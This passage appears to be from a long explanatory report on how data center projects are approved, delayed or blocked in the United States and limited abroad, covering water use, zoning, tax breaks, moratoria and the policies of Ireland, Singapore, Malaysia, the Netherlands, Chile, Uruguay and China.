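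Data centers can also strain a town's water supply even if their national total is small, because utilities can't easily move water over long distances. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. Measures of water stress usually compare an area's total demand with its supply, so they don't show how much a data center adds. But the finding does suggest that developers have given water little weight when choosing sites. Consultants at E3 expect that to change, and projected in 2025 that water would become a bigger constraint than power within five years.

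Consumption matters more in a dry river basin than elsewhere. Homes that withdraw a million gallons typically return 850,000 to 950,000 through the sewers, and a city downstream can use that water again. A data center that withdraws the same amount and evaporates 75% of it returns only 250,000. Using recycled wastewater reduces the demand for drinking water, but it doesn't help downstream users who were relying on that wastewater.

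Estimates of data center water use in Texas vary widely. Lincoln Institute's *Data Drain* cites a projection from the Houston Advanced Research Center and the University of Houston of 49 billion gallons in 2025 and as much as 399 billion in 2030. The Houston center also estimates that existing data centers use 25 billion gallons, or 0.4% of the state's water use. If the state's total use stayed the same, 399 billion gallons would be about 6%. University of Texas at Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* projects 3 to 9% by 2040. Both projections include water for power generation, so a shift to wind and solar power would lower them.

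The disagreement is sharpest around Phoenix. Ceres calculated that data centers there would use 11,000 acre-feet of water a year directly and 44,500 through power generation, according to the Phoenix New Times. Critics objected that Ceres didn't compare its figures with other water use in central Arizona. The total is about 18 billion gallons a year, roughly 4% of what the state's alfalfa farms use.

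That comparison helps a state decide where it could save water, but it is less useful to a city, which can't simply take water from a farm. Western states generally assign water rights by who claimed them first, and some farms have older claims than the cities around them. Some areas near Phoenix already restrict all development because they have no drinking water left to allocate. There, a new data center that needs city water would compete directly with new homes, unless its developer chose dry cooling and the utility could supply the extra power.

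## How projects are approved, delayed and blocked in the United States

Before it can open a data center, a developer needs land, zoning approval, electricity and usually city water, and it often asks for a tax agreement. Several public bodies decide these matters separately, so opponents have more than one chance to stop or change a project. The best chances come early, when residents often don't know about the project.

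### Land and confidentiality

A developer usually starts with an option, a contract that gives it the right to buy land at an agreed price within a set period. For example, it might pay $500,000 for an 18-month option on 500 acres at $40,000 an acre, or $20 million in total. If the county refuses the project, the developer loses the fee and its application costs but doesn't have to buy the land. Because an option costs much less than the land, a developer can pursue several sites and build on only one.

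Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they studied. Developers say secrecy keeps land prices from jumping and hides their plans from competitors. Officials who sign may negotiate for months over a project they can't discuss with their constituents.

Even a public application can be hard to recognize as a data center proposal. In May 2026, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, published advice for local governments on spotting these applications. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) lists the county's warning signs: vague descriptions such as "light industrial" or "technology park", applicants that are limited liability companies, large parcels, heavy demand for power and water, and early contact with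 economic development groups. A warehouse or factory could match several of these, so they are reasons to ask questions but don't prove that a project is a data center.

### Zoning and the other approvals

If local zoning allows data centers "by right", staff only check that the plans meet existing standards, and elected officials don't vote. Otherwise the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission normally makes a recommendation, and the city council or county board votes after a public hearing. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, ended by-right approval in March 2025.

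The board can attach conditions on noise, building height, cooling or distance from homes. In most states, a developer that has its permits and has started building is protected from later zoning changes. The hearing before the board's vote is therefore often residents' last chance to change the site itself, though they can still contest other decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What residents can do |
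|---|---|---|
| Land option | Developer and landowner | Request public records and ask officials about nondisclosure agreements |
| Rezoning or special permit | City council or county board | Speak at hearings, ask for conditions and, in some states, petition for a referendum |
| Local tax agreement | Council, county or development agency | Comment before the vote, where the law requires a hearing |
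| Power contract or tariff | Usually the state utility commission | Send comments or formally join the case |
| Water supply | City or regional water utility | Attend board meetings and ask for the peak-day request |
| Air and water permits | Usually the state environmental regulator | Comment on the draft permit or appeal it |

The order of these steps varies. A developer may secure power before it applies for zoning, and may have spent millions of dollars on studies and deposits by the time of the hearing.

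### When a decision goes to court

Opponents often win lawsuits on procedural grounds. In December 2023, Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 2,100 acres next to a Civil War battlefield for as many as 37 data centers. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezonings because the county hadn't properly advertised the hearing. The developers appealed. After a ruling like this, a county can normally advertise correctly and vote again, because the court hasn't decided whether data centers belong on the land.

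Developers have also sued local governments that rejected their projects. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 2,300 residents, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center campus. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled the next month, letting the campus go ahead in return for about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local needs.

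Saline's rejection of a data center campus that OpenAI and Oracle plan to use lasted about a month. A small local government may not be able to afford a long court case against a developer, even if it might win. The campus would draw 1.4 GW, and in December 2025 Michigan's utility commission approved its power contracts without the full hearing that opponents and the state's attorney general wanted.

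### What a host community gains and loses

The main attraction for a county is property tax. A data center brings few new residents, so the county can collect the tax without building many schools or roads. Counties that tax equipment gain the most, because the computers usually cost far more than the building.

Suppose a county taxes equipment at $4 per $100 of assessed value. It assesses computers at 50% of their cost in the first year and lowers the rate by ten percentage points a year, to 10% in the fifth. A billion dollars of servers would bring in $20 million in the first year, $4 million in the fifth and $60 million over the five years. The revenue falls quickly unless the owner keeps replacing its servers. New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois don't tax most business equipment, so local governments there mainly tax the land and buildings.

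Loudoun County is the strongest case for hosting data centers. It expected about $895 million in tax revenue from them in fiscal year 2025, or roughly $2,000 per resident. That was nearly as much as the $940 million it budgeted to run the county government, excluding schools. Its tax rate on homes fell from about $1.24 per $100 of value in 2012 to about $0.81 in 2025, although rising home values also helped lower it.

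In 2024, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research office, studied five localities with established data centers and found that the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of each locality's revenue.

Most data center jobs are in construction. According to JLARC, a typical 250,000-square-foot building takes 12 to 18 months to build and employs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, then about 50 once it opens. When Meta announced a $10 billion campus on 2,250 acres of farmland in Louisiana, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs, or one for every $20 million invested. A region that keeps attracting new buildings can provide construction work for years, which may help explain the lasting employment gains that Alvarez and colleagues found.

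Data centers harm their neighbors in ways the county budget doesn't record. Fans and chillers run day and night, and many noise ordinances cover loud parties or traffic but not a constant low hum. Farmland rarely returns to farming after a developer has graded and paved it. A landowner may gain a great deal from selling a field, while the family next door gains only a share of the tax revenue.

### Sales-tax exemptions

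Many states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax. If a company buys $20 billion of computers in a state with a 6% sales tax, a full exemption saves the company $1.2 billion, and it saves again whenever it replaces the computers. The cost to states has grown with spending on AI chips. Virginia's exemption cost about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year and about $1.6 billion in 2025.

Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data center exemptions. Texas had raised its estimate of the loss for 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Such large revisions are likely when an exemption has no cap, because its cost depends on how much companies buy.

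How much a state loses from a tax exemption depends on whether the companies would have come anyway. In 2019, JLARC estimated that 90% of the data center investment that received Virginia's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Even so, the state recovered only about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar of sales tax it gave up between 2014 and 2023. Local property taxes are separate, so a county can gain from a project that loses the state money.

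A state that ends its tax exemption for data centers alone risks losing projects to its neighbors, but the risk would shrink if many states ended theirs together. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, said in WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) that lawmakers in many states are considering pausing or ending these subsidies. She said the trend reflects a need for more scrutiny of the industry's use of electricity, water and land.

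### The Stratos project in Utah

A state can also bring in its own development agency, which changes who residents have to persuade. In Box Elder County in northern Utah, a state agency called the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) backed a very large campus called Stratos. The project's public face was Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from television.

On March 26, 2026, a MIDA employee emailed the county's commissioners. The commissioners then discussed the Stratos data center at two meetings before the public heard about it, according to *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* (Carlisle, 2026). By mid-May, opponents were protesting at the state Capitol.

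Water was a concern because the county borders the Great Salt Lake, which has no outlet and fell to a record low in 2022. River water that a campus evaporated would never reach the lake. Grow the Flow, a group that campaigns to restore the lake, held four public forums on the project in two months. A MIDA board member faced questions at the fourth, in July (McKane 2026, *MIDA Board member faces questions at Box Elder data center forum*). KSL's *Utah's Stratos project draws warnings from Virginia's 'Data Center Alley'* reported warnings from people in Loudoun County, Virginia.

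O'Leary blamed the backlash on misinformation, Thurgood (2026) reported in *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half*. But in early June, Utah Senate President Stuart Adams demanded changes, and O'Leary accepted his conditions, which included halving the campus's footprint, according to the Daily Herald's *Changing the plan* (2026). Halving the footprint doesn't necessarily halve the demand for power or water.

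The dispute continued after the concession. In July, some Utah residents sued O'Leary and Fox News over allegations that the residents were Chinese agents. By August, Adams had lost his seat. That month, Governor Spencer Cox called the approval process "not good" and said his office should "play a bigger role" in weighing such projects, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says* (2026). He also called for changes to MIDA.

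Public pressure made the project smaller but did not cancel it. Opponents got their main concession from one powerful legislator, after the agency had approved the project. Cox's reforms would mostly affect later projects.

### How many projects opponents stop

Organizations that count blocked projects use different definitions. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that stopped because of community opposition.

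Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Data Center Watch's total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

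| Quarter | Who counted | What counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Relae | Stopped | 7 | Not given |
| Q1 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Q2 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Q3 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The two organizations measure different things, so the drop from 75 to 16 is not a trend. Another count found 20 cancellations worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If that count and Data Center Watch's are both roughly right, most of the 75 projects were delayed rather than canceled. A delay can mean a postponed vote or a lawsuit that holds up construction for years.

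The dollar values are also rough. They come from developers' announcements and reflect what a finished campus might cost, not money already spent. A project that stalls in one quarter and is canceled in the next could appear in both quarterly totals, so adding them may count it twice. Deciding why a project failed also takes judgment. A developer that can't get power or financing may withdraw during a local dispute, and opponents may get the credit.

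The totals don't show how many developers built elsewhere or came back with a new plan. The developer of Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, came back with a new plan. In August 2025, Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the 290-acre site, which the project needed in order to get city water. The developer kept the site, switched to a cooling design that needs little water, and planned to build outside the city limits. In December, the state utility commission approved the project's power contract. A count made in August would have listed Project Blue as blocked. The vote did reduce the project's planned water use, which had been one of the main objections.

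Construction has continued to grow despite the cancellations. Industrial Info Resources, which sells data on industrial projects, writes in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* that reports of cancellations are real but "not the whole story." But projects that start construction this year were generally approved earlier, so today's opposition would affect construction figures only later.

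Counts of canceled projects also miss some opposition. Local and state governments are increasingly acting before anyone proposes a specific site, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). If new restrictions deter a developer from applying, neither organization has a project to record.

### Local moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to new permits or construction. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Officials mostly intended these pauses to give them time to write standards, not to ban data centers.

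Local moratoriums on data centers vary in length. In July 2026, St. Charles County, Missouri, approved a six-month moratorium and a Maryland county adopted a two-year one. A 2002 US Supreme Court ruling on building around Lake Tahoe influenced these choices. The court held that a 32-month moratorium did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but suggested that courts should view any moratorium longer than a year with "special skepticism". A moratorium is easier to defend in court if the local government uses the time to study the issue and write rules.

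Most zoning codes don't mention data centers, so a county may have to treat one as a warehouse or an office. If a county pauses approvals, staff can use the time to define data centers as a separate use, set noise limits and minimum distances from homes, and require applicants to disclose their peak demand for power and water. Jackson and Bernard collected 17 guides for this work from governments, researchers and advocacy groups, including model ordinances for Kentucky and Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania courts generally require local governments to allow every lawful use of land somewhere, so strict rules are legally safer for a township there than a ban on data centers.

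Aton finds that this shift helps local opponents and makes lobbying harder, because companies face hundreds of governments with different rules. It could also push projects toward counties with fewer staff and weaker rules. If a county does not change its code during a pause, the same project can return under the old code when the pause ends.

### Why most statewide bills have failed

Lawmakers from both parties proposed statewide moratoria on data centers in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, which would have paused large projects for 18 months. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April.

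Mills objected that the bill didn't exempt a project "that enjoys strong local support from its host community and region" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *New York enacts one-year data center ban*). Statewide pauses generally have this weakness, because they protect towns that don't want a data center but also prevent towns that want one from getting it. An exemption for projects with local support would solve this, but it would also encourage developers to win over one small town quickly, even though the effects on power prices and rivers would spread beyond it.

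Other states have set conditions for data centers instead of adopting a moratorium. In March 2026, South Dakota's governor signed two laws that impose new requirements on large data centers. Aton wrote in August that governors and legislators had been hesitant to follow New York, the only state with a moratorium in force at the time.

### New York's pause

New York has not been a leading market for data centers, partly because its commercial electricity prices are among the highest in North America, but developers' interest has grown quickly. In 2022, the state's grid operator had six requests to connect large loads, totaling about 1 GW. By the end of 2025 it had 48, totaling about 12 GW, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

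On June 4, 2026, both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year moratorium on data centers. Advocates had wanted a three-year ban, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had suggested that such decisions were better left to local governments, the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reported.

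New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62 on July 14, before the legislature's bill reached her. The order pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the order with the bill.

| | Executive order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
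| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | New state environmental permits and approvals of any kind |
| How long | Up to a year, or less if the state finishes its review sooner | One year from the governor's signature |
| Who escapes the pause | Developers whose applications the state had already judged complete | Developers that start building by the day of signing |
| Lasting rules | Agencies will develop them | The law sets many of them |

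Towns can still issue their own permits under the order, so a developer can keep pursuing local approval during the pause. The order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. But a developer that has already broken ground has to wait if it still needs a covered state permit and its application wasn't complete on July 14.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the Department of Public Service to prepare a statewide review of data centers' effects on energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. The department must also consider how to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. Options include a state fund that data centers would pay into, upfront payments for grid upgrades and an insurance pool against unused equipment. A separate framework will help towns negotiate for infrastructure, local hiring and direct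 payments. Hochul also wants to repeal the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

Bisnow reports that developers consider New York's 50 MW size limit too low because many new projects exceed 100 MW. Business groups warned that the state's pause on data centers could hurt New York (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Bisnow estimates that the pause affects about $10 billion of planned projects, though much of that was still at an early stage.

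The legislature's bill drew stronger criticism. The Business Council of New York State called its requirements "expansive and unworkable", according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, who leads the state's pipe trades union, objected only to the pause, because his members wanted the jobs and had trained for years to build such sites.

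The bill's permanent rules would matter more than its pause. Data centers of 5 MW or more would have to buy a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, two-thirds by 2035 and 90% by 2040. Developers of sites of 20 MW or more would have to hold a public hearing in a host community at least three months before the state issued a permit. They would have to give residents 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected power use, water use and public subsidies. These disclosures would address the secrecy that Utah residents complained about.

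The bill would also require utilities to propose a separate rate class for large data centers by 2030. Owners of new sites would pay for home energy upgrades and local infrastructure, and builders would have to pay prevailing wages and use American steel.

Its pause would last 12 months, but the state would have 18 months to finish the environmental report. Developers could therefore receive permits up to six months before the state published the findings that the pause was meant to provide. Hochul's order mostly avoids this problem by tying the pause to the review, but only if the department finishes within a year.

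As of December 2, the bill had not yet reached Hochul, who won re-election in November (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Many upstate residents and environmental groups want her to sign it. If she signs it in December, the pause on new permits will run until December 2027, about five months longer than under her order, and will also cover sites between 20 and 50 MW.

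## How other countries limit data centers' power and water

Amsterdam and Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, seven years before New York's governor paused state permits. Ireland's grid operator began turning away new sites around Dublin soon after 2019. Enough time has passed to see how much demand grew anyway and whether developers built across the border instead.

| Place | Main limit | What has followed |
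|---|---|---|
| Ireland | A halt to new connections around Dublin, then a rule that new sites bring their own supply | Dublin is still full, and the new rule is in court |
| Singapore | A pause from 2019 to 2022, then a competition for small amounts of capacity | Developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia |
| Netherlands | A pause around Amsterdam in 2019 and a national one in 2022 | The largest new sites can go in only two northern areas |
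| Chile and Uruguay | Environmental permits for each project | Google switched both of its disputed sites to air cooling |
| China | Efficiency limits in eastern cities and state-chosen hubs elsewhere | Western regions gained sites, some of them underused |

### Ireland's halt around Dublin

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the national statistics office (CSO). Homes in towns and cities used 18%. Almost all of the data centers are in or near Dublin. High-voltage lines there from the 1970s and 1980s had enough spare capacity for EirGrid, which runs the national grid, to sign contracts for 2 GW of data centers without much new construction, according to its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026).

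By 2021 that spare capacity was running out. In November the utility regulator, the CRU, set conditions for new data centers but declined to impose a formal moratorium. The broadcaster RTÉ reported in January 2022 that EirGrid had since confirmed it would connect no new data centers in Dublin for the foreseeable future. Projects already in the pipeline could continue. EirGrid had issued seven warnings of tight supply in a recent 12-month period.

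That exemption mattered a great deal, as the CSO's yearly figures show.

| Year | Data center use | Growth from previous year | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 10% | 23% |

Irish data centers' electricity consumption rose 91% in the four years after the regulator acted, while everyone else's rose 3%. Data centers' growth slowed, and in 2024 it was below the roughly 14% that Berkeley Lab's figures imply for the United States. Barclays blames the halt for stalling the industry, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s data centre appeal fading due to pressure on electricity grid* (2025), but some slowdown was likely anyway in a market that had doubled in three years. EirGrid expects the contracts it has already signed to take data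 centers to 31% of demand by 2034, so a halt that spares signed contracts can take a decade or more to have its full effect.

Some developers tried to get around the halt by seeking gas connections so that they could run on their own power plants, Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid warns Irish government mass exodus of data centers possible* reported. In 2022, councillors in South Dublin voted to block further data centers because they feared a shortage of power for large housing projects. The planning minister overturned the vote, saying it conflicted with national policy, according to RTÉ. The company that connects homes to the grid said in 2025 that it had no backlog there caused by capacity limits.

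### Ireland's rule that new sites bring their own supply

On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced the halt with a national rule. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, summarizes the terms. A site that requests 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, about 10 MW, must provide power plants or storage with at least as much capacity as its connection, on site or nearby. These must sell into the wholesale market, so they also supply homes and businesses. Sites that request between 1 and 10 MVA must generate their own power behind the meter, and smaller sites are exempt.

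Within six years of opening, a data center must also match 80% of its annual electricity use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. A site that averages 70 MW uses about 613 GWh a year, so it would need contracts for about 490 GWh, roughly the output of a 190 MW wind farm. The match is annual, so the site can still run on gas-fired power on a calm night. If an owner doesn't comply, the grid companies can reduce the site's connection or make it interruptible.

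Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, says a power plant can double the cost of building a data center, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). Financing is also harder because these plants can sign capacity contracts for only one year, while other new plants usually get ten.

A new data center has to come with generation, but in Dublin EirGrid can't accept more conventional generators until it has built new 400 kV lines. When a line short-circuits, every generator nearby feeds current into the fault, and the circuit breakers have to interrupt all of it. Dublin's breakers are already close to their limit. Batteries add much less current, but large new loads would also overload lines and transformers. In May 2026 EirGrid still called the region "fully constrained".

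EirGrid found possible room for 150 to 300 MW in Galway, Limerick and Cork, probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers want far more. A survey for the regulator found that the new rule could bring 5.8 GW of additional demand over about 15 years, nearly as much as Ireland's record peak of 6.02 GW, according to a 2026 presentation from the research institute ESRI. The rule gives these projects a way to connect, but the grid doesn't yet have room for most of them.

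The plants would also move the strain from the electricity grid to the gas network. Seventeen planned data centers would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more than Ireland has, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The CRU warns that gas could be hard to find in extreme cold. Data centers are to get cheaper gas if they accept that their supply may be interrupted, an arrangement similar to the flexible electricity service that US grid operators are developing.

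Three environmental groups sued the regulator in April 2026. They argue that the rule breaks Irish and European law and would lock the country into fossil gas, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). The High Court began hearing the case on November 17, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). If the groups win, the regulator may have to rewrite the rule.

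Ireland also has a dispute over electricity bills. A report in September suggested that households pay disproportionately more than large data centers, according to The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026). A lower price per unit for data centers doesn't by itself prove that their costs are being shifted to households.

### Singapore's competition for capacity

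Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 after a decade of construction strained its land, water and electricity. Since 2022 the government has decided how much capacity to add and invited companies to compete for it. It awarded 80 MW in 2023, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and offered at least 200 MW more in December 2025.

The second competition set a maximum PUE of 1.25 and required at least half of each site's power to come from listed green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into the facility. Applicants also had to explain what they would add to the economy through research or training, according to the Economic Development Board (EDB) fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). The government received more than 20 proposals and in August 2026 awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, which will all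 build on Jurong Island, an industrial zone. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026) says officials will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

The two rounds have awarded a total of 280 MW in the four years since the pause ended, about a quarter of the power of one 1 GW campus in the United States. Each winner has promised to exceed the minimum standards. The government could demand this because developers wanted far more capacity than it was offering, while a county with one interested developer has much less leverage.

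### What moved to Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, benefited most from Singapore's pause. It gained about $35 billion of investment from companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The property consultancy JLL expects projects under construction or in planning to raise the state's data center capacity eightfold, to 7,000 MW.

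Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data center can use as much electricity as 22,000 households. At that rate, 7,000 MW of data centers would use as much as about 3 million households. That is also roughly a third of peak demand on peninsular Malaysia's grid, though some of these projects will never open and few sites draw their full capacity.

Johor has approved about 21 million liters of treated water a day for its 19 operating data centers, or 1.05% of the state's output, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). Actual use may be lower. Developers had first asked for 73 million liters. If capacity grew eightfold and each megawatt kept the same allocation, data centers would be allocated more than 8% of the present output. Officials blame drought and El Niño, not data centers, for this year's falling reservoirs. They are probably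 right while the data centers' share is about 1%, but the same drought would leave less water for other users if that share were 8%.

The Johor River also supplies Singapore, which can draw up to 250 million imperial gallons a day from it under a 1962 agreement that runs until 2061. Some of the data centers that Singapore had no room for may therefore depend on the same river.

Johor tightened its vetting of projects in 2024, and late in 2025 it banned two categories of data centers that could each need as much as 50 million liters of water a day, about 2.5% of the state's output. New projects must show where their electricity will come from, and the state's chief minister says engineers must evaluate each water request before a project gets planning permission, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). ZDATA, a Chinese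 operator, says it cools its site with only treated wastewater.

Other states may be less careful. In October a federal minister told Parliament that states sometimes approve projects without considering the available water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). Residents of southern Johor had already held the country's first protests over a data center complex. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that stricter vetting may push some investment to Thailand, where inquiries are rising.

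### The Netherlands' two pauses

In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers for a year. Amsterdam then capped growth until 2030, restricted new sites to a few districts and required a PUE of 1.2. In 2025 the city announced that it would accept no new sites or expansions until at least 2030.

Those city rules didn't cover Zeewolde, a town about 50 km to the east, where Meta planned to build a campus on farmland. The campus would have used about 1.4 TWh a year. The council approved it in December 2021, but national politicians objected and local voters turned against the plan. In February 2022 the national government paused approvals of data centers larger than 10 hectares with connections of at least 70 MW, and Meta withdrew later that year. The permanent rule allows data centers of that size only in parts of two northern municipalities, which have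 room, strong power connections and wind farms nearby.

The Dutch rules limit data centers by location and size, while Singapore limits their total capacity. A Dutch developer can still build many smaller sites elsewhere if the local grid can serve them. In much of the country the grid can't, and thousands of other businesses are also waiting for new or larger connections.

### Google's cooling water in Chile and Uruguay

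In Chile and Uruguay, the disputes concerned single projects during severe droughts. Google received an environmental permit in 2020 for a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Its application allowed for 169 liters of groundwater a second, or about 3.9 million gallons a day. Central Chile had been in drought for a decade, and a residents' group, MOSACAT, campaigned against the plan. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit because the review hadn't properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

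Uruguay's constitution gives drinking water for people priority over other uses. Google first planned a data center near Montevideo that would use 7.6 million liters of tap water a day, roughly what 55,000 people use at home. The public learned the figure only after researcher Daniel Pena sued the environment ministry and a court ordered it to release the records. A few months later, during the 2023 drought, the utility mixed salty estuary water into Montevideo's supply. Google redesigned the data center to be smaller and air-cooled, and construction went ahead in 2024.

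Opponents in both countries got these changes without a national limit on data centers, by using ordinary environmental permits and access to records. Google also had an air-cooled design available that removed most of the objection. Air cooling uses 6 to 10% more electricity over a year, if the Nevada comparison is a guide. That is a good exchange in Uruguay, which gets most of its electricity from dams, wind and other renewable sources. But residents lost several years to the dispute, and Google could have offered air cooling at the start.

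Another weakness of permits is that those based on past temperatures can understate what a site will need ten years later. By then the operator has billions invested in the site, and the town has little choice but to negotiate. In December 2024, Amazon asked the government of Aragon, a dry region of northeastern Spain, to let three existing data centers use 48% more water, citing hotter weather. Amazon's planned new sites there could use more electricity than the whole region did before.

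### China's western hubs

China's government steers where new data centers are built. In 2018, the city of Beijing barred new ones with a PUE of 1.4 or higher, and other eastern cities set similar limits. In 2022, the national government began a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which names eight hubs for new data centers. Four are in the richer east or near large western cities. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which have cheap land and spare wind, solar, coal or hydroelectric power.

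Some computing doesn't need to be near users, so the program's planners try to keep urgent work in the east and send the rest west. A signal in fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so 1,500 km each way adds about 15 milliseconds to a request. That delay doesn't matter for training a model or storing backups, but it can matter for payments or games. Western provinces attract operators by offering cheaper electricity.

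Local governments in western China built data centers faster than customers arrived. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some sites there were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity, and that officials were planning a network to sell the surplus. Data centers also need water as well as spare power, and Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia are among China's driest regions. Dry cooling works well in their cold winters, but evaporating water for cooling in summer would replace a power shortage with a water shortage.

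### Whether early rules prevent conflict

Singapore limited data centers earliest and has had the least public conflict over them. This is weak evidence that early rules prevent conflict, because Singapore has no county boards that could refuse a project, and protests there generally need a police permit. In the Netherlands, Amsterdam's early limits didn't prevent the fight in Zeewolde. Johor banned the most water-intensive data center designs months before its first protests.

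The resource in dispute seems to matter more than timing. Google could remove most of its demand for cooling water by changing equipment, so the water disputes in Santiago and Montevideo ended in redesigns. No such change removes a data center's need for power, and in Dublin the remedy is power lines that take many years to build. Disputes can also continue for years after a project is approved. Irish planners approved a data center near Ennis, in County Clare, in 2024, and the Supreme Court rejected an application to appeal in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026).

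### Whether limits reduce construction or move it

Johor's growth is the best evidence that a limit in one country moves construction to another, but displacement can't explain all of it. Johor's planned data center capacity is five times the roughly 1,400 MW that Singapore had in total. Most of the planned sites are for an AI boom that began after Singapore's pause ended, and Singapore is too small to have hosted them. The pause probably determined where the first wave of construction went, and that wave brought the power lines, contractors and fiber routes that attracted the next. Comparing Johor with similar regions farther from Singapore would give a better estimate of how much growth the pause caused.

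The evidence that limits drive investment away from Ireland comes mostly from people with a stake in the outcome. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reports that EirGrid warned of an exodus and that an industry lobbyist says connection delays deter investors. In the Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid*, an energy expert said companies now build in countries with spare capacity. Developers still want to add about 6 GW in Ireland, though expressing interest costs them almost nothing.

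A data center that moves from Singapore to Malaysia probably also causes more carbon emissions for the same computing, unless its owner pays for new clean power. Singapore generates about 95% of its electricity from natural gas, while Malaysia gets more than 40% from coal. Bridge Data Centres says solar already supplies more than half of the electricity for its sites in Johor.

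## How local disputes have entered elections and party politics

Regulators, ministers and councils set most of the limits on data centers in Ireland, Singapore and the Netherlands. American voters had a more direct role in 2026. They elected governors, legislators and utility commissioners who influence where data centers go and what customers pay for power, and in about 40 places they also voted on data centers.

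### Where the "seven in ten" figure comes from

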